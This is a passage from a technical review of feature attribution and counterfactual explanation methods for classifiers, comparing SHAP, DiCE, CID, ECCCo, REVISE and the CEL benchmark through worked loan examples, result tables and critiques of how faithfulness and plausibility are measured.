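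### How an attribution becomes a suggested change

To score an attribution, Albini and colleagues convert it into a path through the space of inputs. They measure each feature by its quantile $Q$, the share of training examples with a lower value, so that changes in pounds and in years are comparable. They then assume that a person changes only the $k$ features that count most against them, in the direction of the trend, and keeps the proportions between the changes constant. The possible new inputs $x'$ lie on the line

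$$Q(x')=Q(x)+\lambda\,(r\odot\tau\odot s),\qquad \lambda>0,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors feature by feature, $\tau$ holds the trends, and $s$ is 1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest. The weights $r$ are either the SHAP scores themselves or random numbers that represent one person's preferences. As $\lambda$ grows, the person makes more effort. The cheapest point on the line that changes the decision is the counterfactual that the attribution suggests. Its cost is the total shift in quantiles, and the attribution's "counterfactual-ability" is the negative of that cost.

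Suppose each £1,000 of income moves the refused applicant by 3 percentiles and each £1,000 of debt moves them by 4. If they may change only one feature, the ordinary attribution points to income, which must rise by £15,000, or 45 percentiles. The attribution with the counterfactual background points to debt, which they must clear, a move of 40 percentiles. This move is smaller, so the counterfactual background has the higher counterfactual-ability. But if £1,000 of income were worth only 2 percentiles, the rise in income would be a move of 30 percentiles, and the ordinary attribution would have the higher counterfactual-ability.

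Plausibility here means how realistic a counterfactual is. Albini and colleagues measure it as the negative of the average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the data, so counterfactuals closer to real cases score higher.

They tested both measures on home-equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and a dataset that relates wine quality to chemical measurements. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees. Some attributions lead to a line that never crosses the decision boundary, which makes the required change infinite, so the sizes of the changes can't be averaged. The researchers therefore took up to 4,000 inputs with unfavourable predictions from each dataset and counted how often Counterfactual SHAP gave the smaller change, minus how often it gave the larger one. The table shows this margin, in percentage points, over the strongest competing method,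 SHAP with a background of examples that the model classifies differently.

| Features the person may change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Most of the margins are modest. If there were no ties, a 6.3-point margin would mean that Counterfactual SHAP gave the easier change about 53% of the time. Counterfactual SHAP did worse on both credit datasets when the person could change only one feature. Its suggestions were more plausible than every rival's on all three datasets.

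The comparison also gives Counterfactual SHAP two advantages at once, a counterfactual background and trends fitted to each input. Its rivals had one fixed direction per feature, which the researchers took from the feature's correlation with the label. When the researchers enlarged the background on the wine data from 100 neighbours to 1,000, the margin with five features fell from 9.7 to −37.0. The training set has only 3,428 wines, so the 1,000 nearest counterfactuals must overlap heavily with the rival's background and should give similar attributions. The trends are therefore the most likely source of such a large gap. A test that gave every method the same directions would show how much the counterfactual background contributes by itself.

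Results were also worse with too few neighbours. With a single counterfactual as background, the five-feature margin on home-equity credit was −31.7. Counterfactual SHAP also has the advantage of picking its neighbours by the same quantile distance that defines the cost. No people took part, so the straight-line path remains an assumption about how they would use an attribution, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may vary dramatically with context.

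### When SHAP scores and counterfactual frequencies coincide

DiCE's importance scores count how often counterfactuals change each feature. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a count can equal a SHAP attribution. For the two to be equal, SHAP must use the counterfactuals as its background and explain the predicted label, 0 or 1, instead of the model's continuous output. When a counterfactual changes $c$ features, the count must give each of them a share of $1/c$, so that the shares add up to 1. Each counterfactual must also be "maximally sparse", meaning that restoring any of the changed features, alone or together, brings back the original label.

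To prove this, we take one such counterfactual and restore the original values in random order. The first changed feature we restore brings back the original label, and later ones make no further difference. Each of the $c$ changed features is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of $1/c$, which equals its share in the count. Averaging over many counterfactuals preserves this equality. The result also holds for every other rule that splits the credit equally when all the changed features are needed, including the Banzhaf value, another measure of power from voting theory.

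Without maximal sparsity, the scores can differ widely. In an example from the same work, a model has six yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when $x_1$ is on and either $x_2$ is on or both $x_3$ and $x_4$ are. All six are on in the input, and the counterfactual switches off the first five. The count gives each of these five features 1/5. SHAP gives $x_1$ a score of 7/12, $x_2$ 3/12, $x_3$ and $x_4$ 1/12 each, and $x_5$ zero, because the model ignores it. Switching off $x_1$ would have been enough, as would switching off $x_2$ with either $x_3$ or $x_4$. (The paper gives the minimal sets as $x_1$ with $x_2$, and $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_4$, but those are the smallest sets that keep the output at 1.)

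The experiments on home-equity credit, Lending Club and Adult-Income measured how much each condition changes the ranking of features, using a correlation where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Splitting the credit into shares barely changed the rankings (0.97 to 0.99). Replacing the model's output with its label changed them slightly (0.89, or 0.94 to 0.97 when the counterfactuals were already maximally sparse). Making the counterfactuals maximally sparse changed the SHAP rankings considerably (0.43 to 0.84) and sometimes changed the frequency rankings almost completely (0.03 to 0.77). The SHAP variants also had similar necessity, sufficiency and counterfactual-ability, whereas the results for frequency scores depended heavily on sparsity.

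The lowest correlations are probably due largely to the use of the 100 nearest neighbours, again, as counterfactuals. Two real borrowers differ in almost every numerical feature, so a plain count gives most of these features nearly the same score. A generator that changes few features would reduce this problem. Even so, the theorem shows that a frequency score can't distinguish a feature that had to change for the label to change from one that merely changed along with it.

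### Importance from successful and failed counterfactuals

Counterfactual Importance Distribution, or CID, the method that Conti and colleagues tested against DiCE's scores, doesn't require sparse counterfactuals. For each input, DiCE generates 50 successful attempts to change the label and 50 failed ones. CID then takes one feature at a time and estimates a smooth density of its values among the successes, $p$, and among the failures, $q$. The feature's importance is

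$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}.$$

The score is 0 if the densities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose successful attempts for the refused applicant are spread evenly over incomes from £40,000 to £60,000, and failed ones over incomes from £30,000 to £50,000. The shared area is 0.5 and the combined area is 1.5, so income scores 0.67. If debts have the same distribution in both groups, debt scores 0, even if every counterfactual changes it.

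The diabetes classifier was a logistic regression, and the heart disease classifier was a random forest. The researchers averaged CID and DiCE scores over ten runs.

| Test | Data | CID | DiCE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, higher is better | Diabetes | 0.54 ± 0.26 | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.13 |
| Deletion, higher is better | Heart | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 1.82 ± 0.08 |
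| Retention, lower is better | Diabetes | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.28 |
| Retention, lower is better | Heart | 2.21 ± 0.14 | 2.72 ± 0.12 | 2.70 ± 0.13 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |

The heart scores can't be on the scale the published formula defines, because an average of differences between probabilities can't exceed 1. Readers can use them to rank the methods but not to compare the two datasets.

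CID's large lead on the diabetes data is suspicious, because the best possible ranking for a logistic regression is known. These tests replace a feature with its average, which changes the log-odds by the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If SHAP explains the log-odds against a background with the same averages, that product is the feature's SHAP score. Removing features in order of how strongly they support the prediction then lowers the predicted class's probability at least as fast as any other order, so SHAP should have matched or beaten CID. One likely reason it didn't is that the researchers ranked SHAP scores by absolute value, as they did when they measured agreement between methods. That ranking can remove early a feature that strongly opposes the prediction, which raises the probability.

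CID's results are also sensitive to technical choices. Its deletion score on the diabetes data fell from 0.54 to 0.16, close to the scores of SHAP and LIME, with either of two other standard ways of smoothing the densities. It fell to 0.12 with a different counterfactual generator. On the same data, CID's top four features overlapped with those of the other methods by 46 to 57%. Two random sets of four from the dataset's eight features would overlap by 50% on average. Conti and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that CID gives a complementary view of the model. But changing the smoothing method left only 24 to 27% of CID's original top four in place, so much of the disagreement may come from how the densities are estimated.

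### Whether deletion is a sound yardstick

These scores also depend on how the classifier handles inputs with features removed, and there is no neutral way to remove a feature. If an application form records home ownership as 0 or 1, replacing the answer with an average of 0.3 creates an input that no applicant could have. If a classifier's confidence falls when only fragments of a film review remain, its prediction may have depended on the missing words, or it may handle fragments badly.

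Ge and colleagues avoid missing values because they edit the features that an explanation selects instead of deleting them. For categorical data, their algorithm tries combinations of other values. For text, it adjusts the vectors $w_j$ that represent the selected words to new vectors $w'_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \lVert w_j-w'_j\rVert^2+\alpha\,p(\hat y\mid x'),$$

where $p(\hat y\mid x')$ is the probability that the changed text $x'$ keeps its original label $\hat y$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that goal. The search removes the ambiguity between "good" and "bad" that deletion creates, but it only partly solves the distribution problem. Nothing in the formula requires the new vector to match a real word or the new sentence to make sense. On tabular data, nothing prevents the search from pairing an age of 16 with a doctorate.

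To check the score against a logistic regression's coefficients, they ranked six sources of explanations, including LIME, a random choice of features and the coefficients themselves. On income data, the counterfactual score reproduced the true order, a rank correlation of 1.0, while deletion reached 0.73. On film reviews, the counterfactual score reached 0.87 and deletion 0.73. Six items form only 15 pairs, so 0.73 corresponds to two pairs in the wrong order and 0.87 to one. Both of the pairs that deletion misordered on the income data came from ranking LIME too low. The results are encouraging for counterfactual inputs, but a difference of one or two pairs is too small to show that they work better than deletion.

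### Two ways of removing words from a text

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the idea of removing words but add two safeguards. They remove the words in more than one way, and they compare each explanation with random choices of the same number of words. Their main experiments are retention tests. They keep the top-ranked 20% of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate the share of the prediction that survives:

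$$\frac{s(r)-s(\varnothing)}{s(x)-s(\varnothing)},$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's score for its prediction on the full text, $s(r)$ the score after the intervention and $s(\varnothing)$ the score on an empty text. In one example, a model gives a positive film review a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, and an empty text gives 0.50, so the two words preserve 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the prediction. If they do better than 46 of 50 random pairs, the explanation's win rate is 92%. A method that chose words at random would have a win rate of about 50%.

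The first kind of intervention deletes all the other words. The second, called retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other examples, after filtering out words that reveal the label. The text keeps its normal length and looks more natural, but the new words may themselves shift the prediction. In the film example, the replacement words are "slow" and "familiar", and the win rate falls to 44%.

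The study covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets and in six other languages. The attributions came from attention weights and from gradients. The largest English gap between the two interventions was 44 percentage points, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention weights looked very good with deletion (a win rate of 86.4%) but worse than random with infill (42.6%). This gap was extreme, since the median gap for attention was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6 across the 21 combinations of models and datasets with short English texts. For Qwen 2.5 on the same sentence task, the win rates were 77.3% with deletion and 77.5% with infill.

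On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of those 21 cases. On long film reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models, and the win rate of Llama 3.2's attention weights was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with infill. Because the direction of the difference varies, subtracting a constant can't correct for deletion's bias. Random baselines help, because the random choices undergo the same damage, but the interventions still give different results. Basu and Chakraborty discuss another remedy, which is to fine-tune the model on damaged inputs before testing it. This requires access to the model's weights, and the test then applies to an altered model.

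They report worse-than-random faithfulness, meaning a win rate below 50%, in 18 of the 56 English deletion tests. Nine of those 18 win rates are between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals published for other win rates extend up to about five points either way, so many of these explanations are hard to distinguish from random ones. Only two of the 56 win rates are below 40%. Gradients produced 14 of the 18 results, and some of their failures are clear. Their win rate for GPT-2 on the sentence task was only 29.5%. On several short film reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked the word "a" first and ignored the adjectives, and every random choice did better. A raw deletion or retention score would not have shown any of this because it has no chance level.

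### Faithfulness and plausibility again

Basu and Chakraborty also compared each explanation's win rate with its plausibility, measured as overlap with the words people marked as reasons. For three models on the sentence task, the absolute correlation was below 0.04. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are independent, whereas Lu and Ma found that Shapley values and LIME did well on both.

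The two findings are compatible because Lu and Ma compared methods, using averages over many texts, while Basu and Chakraborty compared individual texts under a single method. A method that usually picks sensible and influential words can score well on both averages, even if it agrees best with people on some texts and best preserves the prediction on others. The studies also used different attribution methods, since the recent one didn't test Shapley values or LIME on its seven language models.

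The near-zero correlation is weak evidence for a general rule. It comes from a single dataset, and one of the three models, GPT-2, did no better than guessing on this three-way task, with 31 to 34% accuracy across the prompts the researchers tried. There is no reason to expect a model that can't do the task to rely on the words that people consider decisive.

Lu and Ma found the opposite with BERT and RoBERTa models they had trained for each task. They ran the faithfulness tests on word rankings that GPT-4 produced from the text and the label, without access to the classifier's workings. On newsgroup posts classified by BERT, the deletion score was 0.89 for Shapley values, 0.69 for LIME and 0.58 for GPT-4, but 0.44 for raw attention weights and at most 0.27 for the other methods. GPT-4's rankings were thus more faithful than those of several methods that use the network's internals.

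Plausibility and faithfulness can agree when a classifier has learned to use the words that a person would use. This agreement depends partly on the classifier, so it may not hold for one that relies on a shortcut, which is when an explanation is most needed. For example, LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the message-header word "Posting", which someone ranking words by their meaning would be unlikely to choose.

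### SHAP scores at an input and at its counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also be used to test how stable an attribution is. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) run DiCE several times on each input with different random seeds, remove duplicate counterfactuals and keep the nearest ones. They then calculate SHAP scores for the original input and each counterfactual, using the same background, and measure how far each feature's score shifts. They do this for logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of decision trees on four datasets from fairness research, and compare the shifts between groups of people.

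A large shift in SHAP scores between an input and its counterfactual isn't necessarily a fault. At the refused applicant's counterfactual income of £45,000, the income score relative to the average applicant rises from −20 to 2 × (45 − 40) = +10, and the debt score stays at −18. The income score rises by 30 points because the model's output rises by 30, from 30 to 60. SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the output and the background average. A counterfactual changes the output enough to cross the decision boundary, so at least one score has to shift.

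A feature's score can change for good reason even when the feature does not. The earlier lender required both a steady job and a clean credit record, and an applicant with both got a score of 0.375 for the job. If only the credit record turns bad, the job's score falls to 0.125. Keeping it at 0.375 would misdescribe the lender, because a steady job no longer secures the loan.

Comparisons between groups need similar care. If one group's members lie further from the decision boundary, their counterfactuals must change the output more, and their SHAP scores will shift more even if SHAP works equally well for everyone. Käsbohrer and colleagues report the distance to the boundary alongside the shifts, which helps readers detect this effect. Showing that SHAP itself is unstable would require finding shifts that the model's behaviour doesn't explain, for example by calculating exact Shapley values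 at both points or by repeating an approximate calculation at the same point.

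## ECCCo and CEL, two comparisons of counterfactual generators

Counterfactuals can test or replace an attribution only if they are good evidence about the classifier, and that depends on the generator. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used three generators to turn the same handwritten nine from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, into a seven. The classifier was a small neural network that got more than 90% of test digits right. It gave all three results a very high probability of being a seven, so all three are valid, but they look very different. The Wachter method's image is almost indistinguishable from the original. The image from a method by Schut and colleagues, which searches for confident predictions, looks like an input altered to fool a classifier. REVISE's image looks much more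 like a real seven. Validity therefore can't show which counterfactual best explains the network.

### Realism from a second model

REVISE uses a variational autoencoder, a separate network trained on the same images, to make its counterfactuals realistic. The autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. REVISE changes the code instead of the pixels, so it only proposes images that the autoencoder can produce. Newer counterfactual generators for images use diffusion models in a similar role.

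Viewers may wrongly credit the classifier with what the autoencoder has learned. Suppose a classifier labels an image a seven whenever a patch on the left is empty, where a nine's loop would pass. The autoencoder has never learned to draw half a loop, so any code that clears the patch also removes the rest of the loop. The viewer sees a well-formed seven and may conclude that the classifier has learned the shape of a seven, although its label depends only on that patch.

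A filter can have the same effect. For decisions such as loan applications, *P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) searches a grid of possible changes and discards every valid counterfactual that an outlier detector flags as unlike the data. This is meant to avoid telling a young applicant to have large investments, which few young people have. The filter is sensible for the applicant, who needs a change they could make. But an auditor may want to know if the classifier would accept such an unlikely person, and the filter removes that evidence.

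### Changes that look like noise

The almost unchanged nine shows the opposite failure. It resembles an adversarial example, an input altered to make a classifier err. The Wachter objective can produce both counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the results coincide. They assume that the classifier is roughly linear near the input, with a score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ and a decision boundary at 0. With a squared distance, the Wachter objective and an attack called DeepFool then change the input by

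$$\delta_{\text{Wachter}}=\frac{-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,\qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}}=\frac{-f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on distance. The two become identical as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. (The paper gives a non-zero $\lambda$ for the match, but at that value its own formula misses the boundary.) The refused loan applicant is 30 points short, and $w$ is (2, −3) per £1,000 of income and debt. Both methods therefore propose about £4,600 more income and £6,900 less debt, which nobody would call an attack.

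Using a generative model doesn't separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples either. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE, a counterfactual generator built on a variational autoencoder, has the same objective as an attack that searches for "natural" adversarial examples, if both use the same generative model and are allowed to change every feature.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ partly in how they relate to the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual only needs a different prediction, right or wrong. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant learns that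 the bank would have accepted her with €5,000 more salary and one loan fewer. She could instead get the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which would fool the system because nothing about her has changed.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and attribute the difference between them to what the changed features mean to people. For example, an applicant understands what a higher salary is, but a slightly brighter pixel means nothing to a viewer. They conclude that explaining deep networks well will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

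A counterfactual that looks like noise still describes the classifier correctly, and it may even show what the classifier uses. Freiesleben reviews several theories of why adversarial examples exist. In one, from 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attribute them to patterns in the training data that predict the label very well but people don't use. If that is right, a generator restricted to realistic images can hide the patterns that make a classifier accurate.

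### Faithfulness as fit to a learned distribution

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define plausibility and faithfulness separately. A counterfactual is plausible if it could be a draw from $p(x\mid y^+)$, the true distribution of inputs in the target class $y^+$. It is faithful if it could be a draw from $p_\theta(x\mid y^+)$, the distribution of that class implied by the classifier's parameters $\theta$.

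An ordinary classifier outputs the probability of each label for a given input, so it isn't obvious that it implies any distribution of inputs. The researchers borrow one from energy-based modelling. Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. They define the energy $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x\mid y^+)$ as the negative of the target class's logit and treat low-energy inputs as probable. To draw a sample, they start from a random input and repeat the step

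$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\phi}{2}\nabla_x\mathcal{E}_\theta(x_j\mid y^+)+\sigma r_j$$

500 times, where $r_j$ is random noise. Each step moves the input towards a higher logit and adds a little noise.

Unfaithfulness is the counterfactual's average distance from such samples, and implausibility is its average distance from training examples in the target class. Lower is better for both. The distance is Euclidean for tables and a measure of structural difference for images.

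The samples are a questionable standard for a classifier that has only learned to separate classes. In theory, $\sigma$ should be the square root of $\phi$, about 1.41 for the researchers' value of 2, but they follow common practice and set it to 0.01. The procedure therefore mostly moves towards higher logits, and an ordinary classifier's logit may have no maximum. If the bank's points were the logit for acceptance, 500 steps would add £1 million to an applicant's income and take £1.5 million off their debt. A counterfactual with an income of £45,000 would then be rated very unfaithful, although it describes the bank's rule perfectly.

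A classifier's predictions also don't determine this distribution. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between logits, but it changes the energy and therefore the samples. The same counterfactual can thus have different faithfulness scores under two classifiers that make identical predictions on every input.

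Averaging the distances causes a smaller problem. The researchers average them so that a single odd neighbour can't make a counterfactual look plausible. However, if a class forms a ring of radius 1, the empty centre would get a better score than a real member, because the centre is 1 away from every member, while a real member is about 1.27 away from the others on average.

### How ECCCo works and how it compared

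ECCCo, short for Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals, searches for the input that minimises

$$L_{\text{clf}}(x',y^+)+\lambda_1\,\text{cost}(x')+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'\mid y^+)+\lambda_3\,\Omega\big(C_\theta(x';\alpha)\big).$$

The first two terms are the usual prediction loss and distance from the original. The third keeps the counterfactual where the target logit is high.

The last term penalises uncertainty using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide which labels are credible for an input. Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of at least 0.3 on 90% of held-out examples. At an error rate $\alpha$ of 10%, the set $C_\theta$ of credible labels for a new input then contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Two labels may qualify near a boundary, but only one does deeper inside a class. The penalty $\Omega$ grows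 with a smoothed count of the labels in the set. The variant ECCCo+ runs the search on the data's principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared both versions with the Wachter method, Schut's method and REVISE on eight datasets: three synthetic, three tabular and two of images. Some classifiers were ordinary neural networks, and others were joint energy models, which learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. Each run used 100 randomly chosen inputs, and there were 50 runs for each synthetic or tabular dataset and 10 for each image dataset. The searches continued after the label flipped so that the counterfactuals wouldn't be left close to the decision boundary. The table shows the results for ensembles of five networks on California Housing, a dataset of house prices.

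| Classifier | Generator | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility | Distance from original | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.71 | 1.98 | 4.77 | 100% |
| | ECCCo+ | 3.92 | 1.25 | 4.22 | 97% |
| | REVISE | 3.98 | 0.61 | 5.42 | 74% |
| | Schut | 4.02 | 1.20 | 1.55 | 100% |
| | Wachter | 4.06 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 100% |
| Joint energy models | ECCCo | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.28 | 100% |
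| | ECCCo+ | 1.29 | 0.62 | 3.41 | 100% |
| | REVISE | 1.42 | 0.63 | 5.29 | 62% |
| | Schut | 1.61 | 1.13 | 3.08 | 100% |
| | Wachter | 1.72 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 100% |

With the ordinary networks, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 9% lower than the Wachter method's, but its implausibility was 71% higher. With the joint energy models, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 18% lower and its implausibility 30% lower. REVISE was almost exactly as faithful as ECCCo on the joint energy models, even though its realism comes from a separate autoencoder. This makes sense if the autoencoder and the joint energy models had learned similar distributions. But REVISE's counterfactuals were more than twice as far from the original input as ECCCo's, and over a third of them were invalid.

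On MNIST, the methods hardly differ in faithfulness. For a single ordinary network, ECCCo scored 0.243 and the Wachter method 0.247. The researchers mark this gap as larger than two standard deviations, so it was consistent across runs, but it is less than 2% of the score. Schut's method seems to produce plausible counterfactuals on these images, but at most 16% of them were valid, whichever classifier was used.

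ECCCo also has an advantage in this test because it minimises the same energy that determines where the samples lie. The energy term accounts for nearly all of its lead. Without that term, unfaithfulness with the ordinary ensemble on California Housing rose from 3.71 to 4.05, almost the Wachter method's score. Removing the conformal term instead changed unfaithfulness by only 0.01.

An inconsistency in the results casts further doubt on the scale. An earlier version of ECCCo penalised the distance to the samples directly, and the researchers discarded it partly because it was slow. With the energy-based penalties switched off, both versions should solve the same problem. For a single ordinary network on California Housing, their counterfactuals have the same average distance, implausibility, uncertainty and validity, but their unfaithfulness is 1.25 for one version and 3.98 for the other.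 The most likely reason is that the researchers scored them against different sets of samples. If so, the choice of samples can affect the unfaithfulness score far more than the choice of generator does.

### Whether faithfulness and plausibility coincide

Altmeyer and colleagues expect the two qualities to coincide for models that have learned the data well. They conclude that ECCCo's counterfactuals are plausible if and only if the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data. Their results for ensembles show that a classifier can be highly accurate without having learned such a picture.

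| Data | Accuracy, joint energy | Accuracy, ordinary | ECCCo implausibility, joint energy | ECCCo implausibility, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (synthetic) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| California Housing | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.98 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.16 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

On the first three datasets, the two kinds of classifier are about equally accurate, but the implausibility of the counterfactuals is more than twice as high for the ordinary networks. A classifier can separate the classes well without learning what members of each class look like. These results support the narrower claim that faithful counterfactuals become plausible when a classifier has also learned to generate its inputs.

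On MNIST, even the narrower claim fails by the researchers' own measure, on which lower scores are better. ECCCo's digits were least plausible with the joint energy models, scoring 0.45 and 0.46, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for the other three classifiers. The Wachter method did better than all of these, with scores of about 0.34 to 0.35. ECCCo+ scored 0.30 or 0.31 with every classifier. Since its plausibility barely depended on the classifier, it probably came from the principal components, which are computed from the data. ECCCo+ may therefore have a milder form of the problem that the researchers see in REVISE.

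The implausibility measure may also be at fault. Altmeyer and colleagues found that ECCCo+'s digits looked much better than REVISE's, even though REVISE scored slightly better on implausibility. They add that REVISE's images improved with larger search steps.

### CEL, a benchmark of 14 methods

In July 2026, Furman and colleagues released CEL, a library and benchmark with 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets. Earlier studies had used different data splits, classifiers and measures, so readers couldn't tell whether a method scored better because of its design or the set-up. CEL's main predecessor is CARLA, a Python library from 2021 that combined several generators, datasets and measures. CEL keeps the classifiers, preprocessing and constraints the same for every comparison, which CARLA didn't do.

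The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation, splitting each dataset into five parts and using each part once for testing and four times for training. In every round, the researchers train a classifier, replace the true labels with the classifier's predictions, and fit a density estimator to each predicted class. They then generate counterfactuals for test inputs outside the target class and calculate each counterfactual's log density. The estimator is a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that models each feature given the ones before it and so can calculate a density for any input.

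The relabelling matters when the classifier makes mistakes. If a bank accepts someone who later defaults, that person belongs among the accepted applicants when explaining the bank's decisions. But the classifier influences the estimator only through these labels, so two classifiers that label the training data identically lead to the same estimator, even if they treat other inputs differently. Log-density therefore measures how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases with the desired prediction, which is plausibility rather than ECCCo's faithfulness.

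The main results compare seven methods that explain single inputs. They cover seven classification datasets and are averaged over logistic regression and a neural network. Most methods reached perfect validity. CADEX, which adapts adversarial examples, was only moderately successful on data with both numbers and categories but produced the closest counterfactuals. PPCEF and CCHVAE came next on distance and had high log-densities, while CADEX and DiCE had lower ones. DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, which builds on real cases, produced much more distant counterfactuals. CCHVAE was the fastest, at 11.7 seconds on average, and CEGP, which steers the search towards typical examples of a class, was the slowest, at 474 seconds.

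PPCEF's high log-density is less impressive than it looks, because the method uses a flow to make its counterfactuals probable and CEL then scores them with a flow. Two of CEL's authors also helped to develop PPCEF. This doesn't make the result wrong, but another measure of plausibility could favour another method. CEL also includes outlier scores, and it concludes that SACE, not PPCEF, stays closest to the data.

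Methods that fit one explanation to a whole dataset performed worse. AReS, which produces general rules for changing a decision, reached a validity of only 17% on the Adult census data. On regression tasks, where the goal was to raise the predicted value by 20% of its range, the Wachter method was about as accurate as CEARM, the only other method compared. It was also nine times as fast, and its counterfactuals were much more plausible by log-density, although its objective has no plausibility term.

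CEL includes no attribution methods and no measure of faithfulness, so a high rank in it doesn't show that a generator reveals more about a classifier than SHAP does. A generator that offered every refused applicant the same typical successful applicant as a counterfactual would have perfect validity, a high log-density and almost no running time. It would do badly on distance and sparsity, but none of the five measures would test whether its users could work out how the bank weighs income against debt.

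### Whether people agree with the plausibility scores

ECCCo and CEL both score plausibility without involving people. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey that found user tests of any kind in only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals. The few comparisons of methods they review gave mixed results. In one, participants rated a newer method's counterfactuals as more typical and realistic than those from a Wachter-style search. Another found no evidence that people could distinguish counterfactuals chosen with a density estimate from those chosen without one.

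Delaney and colleagues had people make counterfactuals. They took 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified and showed each one to 42 computer science students, along with the wrong label and the right one. The students edited the image to help the program label it correctly. Half had instructions to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers averaged the edits of each image and compared the result with counterfactuals from four generators: the Wachter method, REVISE, CEM, and VLK. The last two use autoencoders to stay close to the data.

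Even when trying to change as little as possible, the students changed the digits much more than the Wachter method, CEM and VLK did. REVISE's changes were about as large as the students'. Averaging several people's edits can only reduce the measured distance, so the individual edits were, if anything, larger. People tended to complete a digit or add a missing part, such as a helicopter's rotor blades, whereas the generators other than REVISE mostly altered a few pixels.

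The researchers then scored the human and machine images with several established measures. The table shows four of them for the digits.

| Source of the counterfactual | Classifier's confidence (higher is better) | Autoencoder error ratio (lower is better) | Local outlier score (higher is better) | Usefulness as training data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7 |
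| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3 |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50.1 |

The confidence score is the network's average probability for the target class when random neurons are switched off. The error ratio compares how well two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on the original class, reconstruct the image. The outlier score compares an image with its ten nearest neighbours. The last column shows the accuracy of a simple classifier trained only on these images, as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on 50 typical digits.

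Human edits came first on three of the four measures, though often narrowly. The exception was the local outlier score, on which REVISE did far better than human edits and the other methods, but REVISE came last on the confidence score. On the doodles, REVISE also had a better error ratio than people, 0.99 to 1.02, although it failed to produce a counterfactual for many of them. Counterfactuals that resemble human edits could therefore score well or badly in a benchmark, depending on the measure used. The study didn't include CEL's log-density or ECCCo's average distance, so how well those match human judgement remains unknown.

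The confidence score also favours people for a reason unrelated to realism. The Wachter method looks for the nearest point across the boundary, where the network's confidence is bound to be low, while a person's drawing of a complete five usually falls well inside the class.

The study shows what explanations people produce, but the students didn't rate the machine-made images, so it doesn't show which explanations they would find realistic or learn from. The students also had no information about how the network worked. When they added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled a mushroom, their drawings reflected what they expected a helicopter to look like. If the network had relied on line thickness, a faithful counterfactual would have changed the thickness instead of adding blades.

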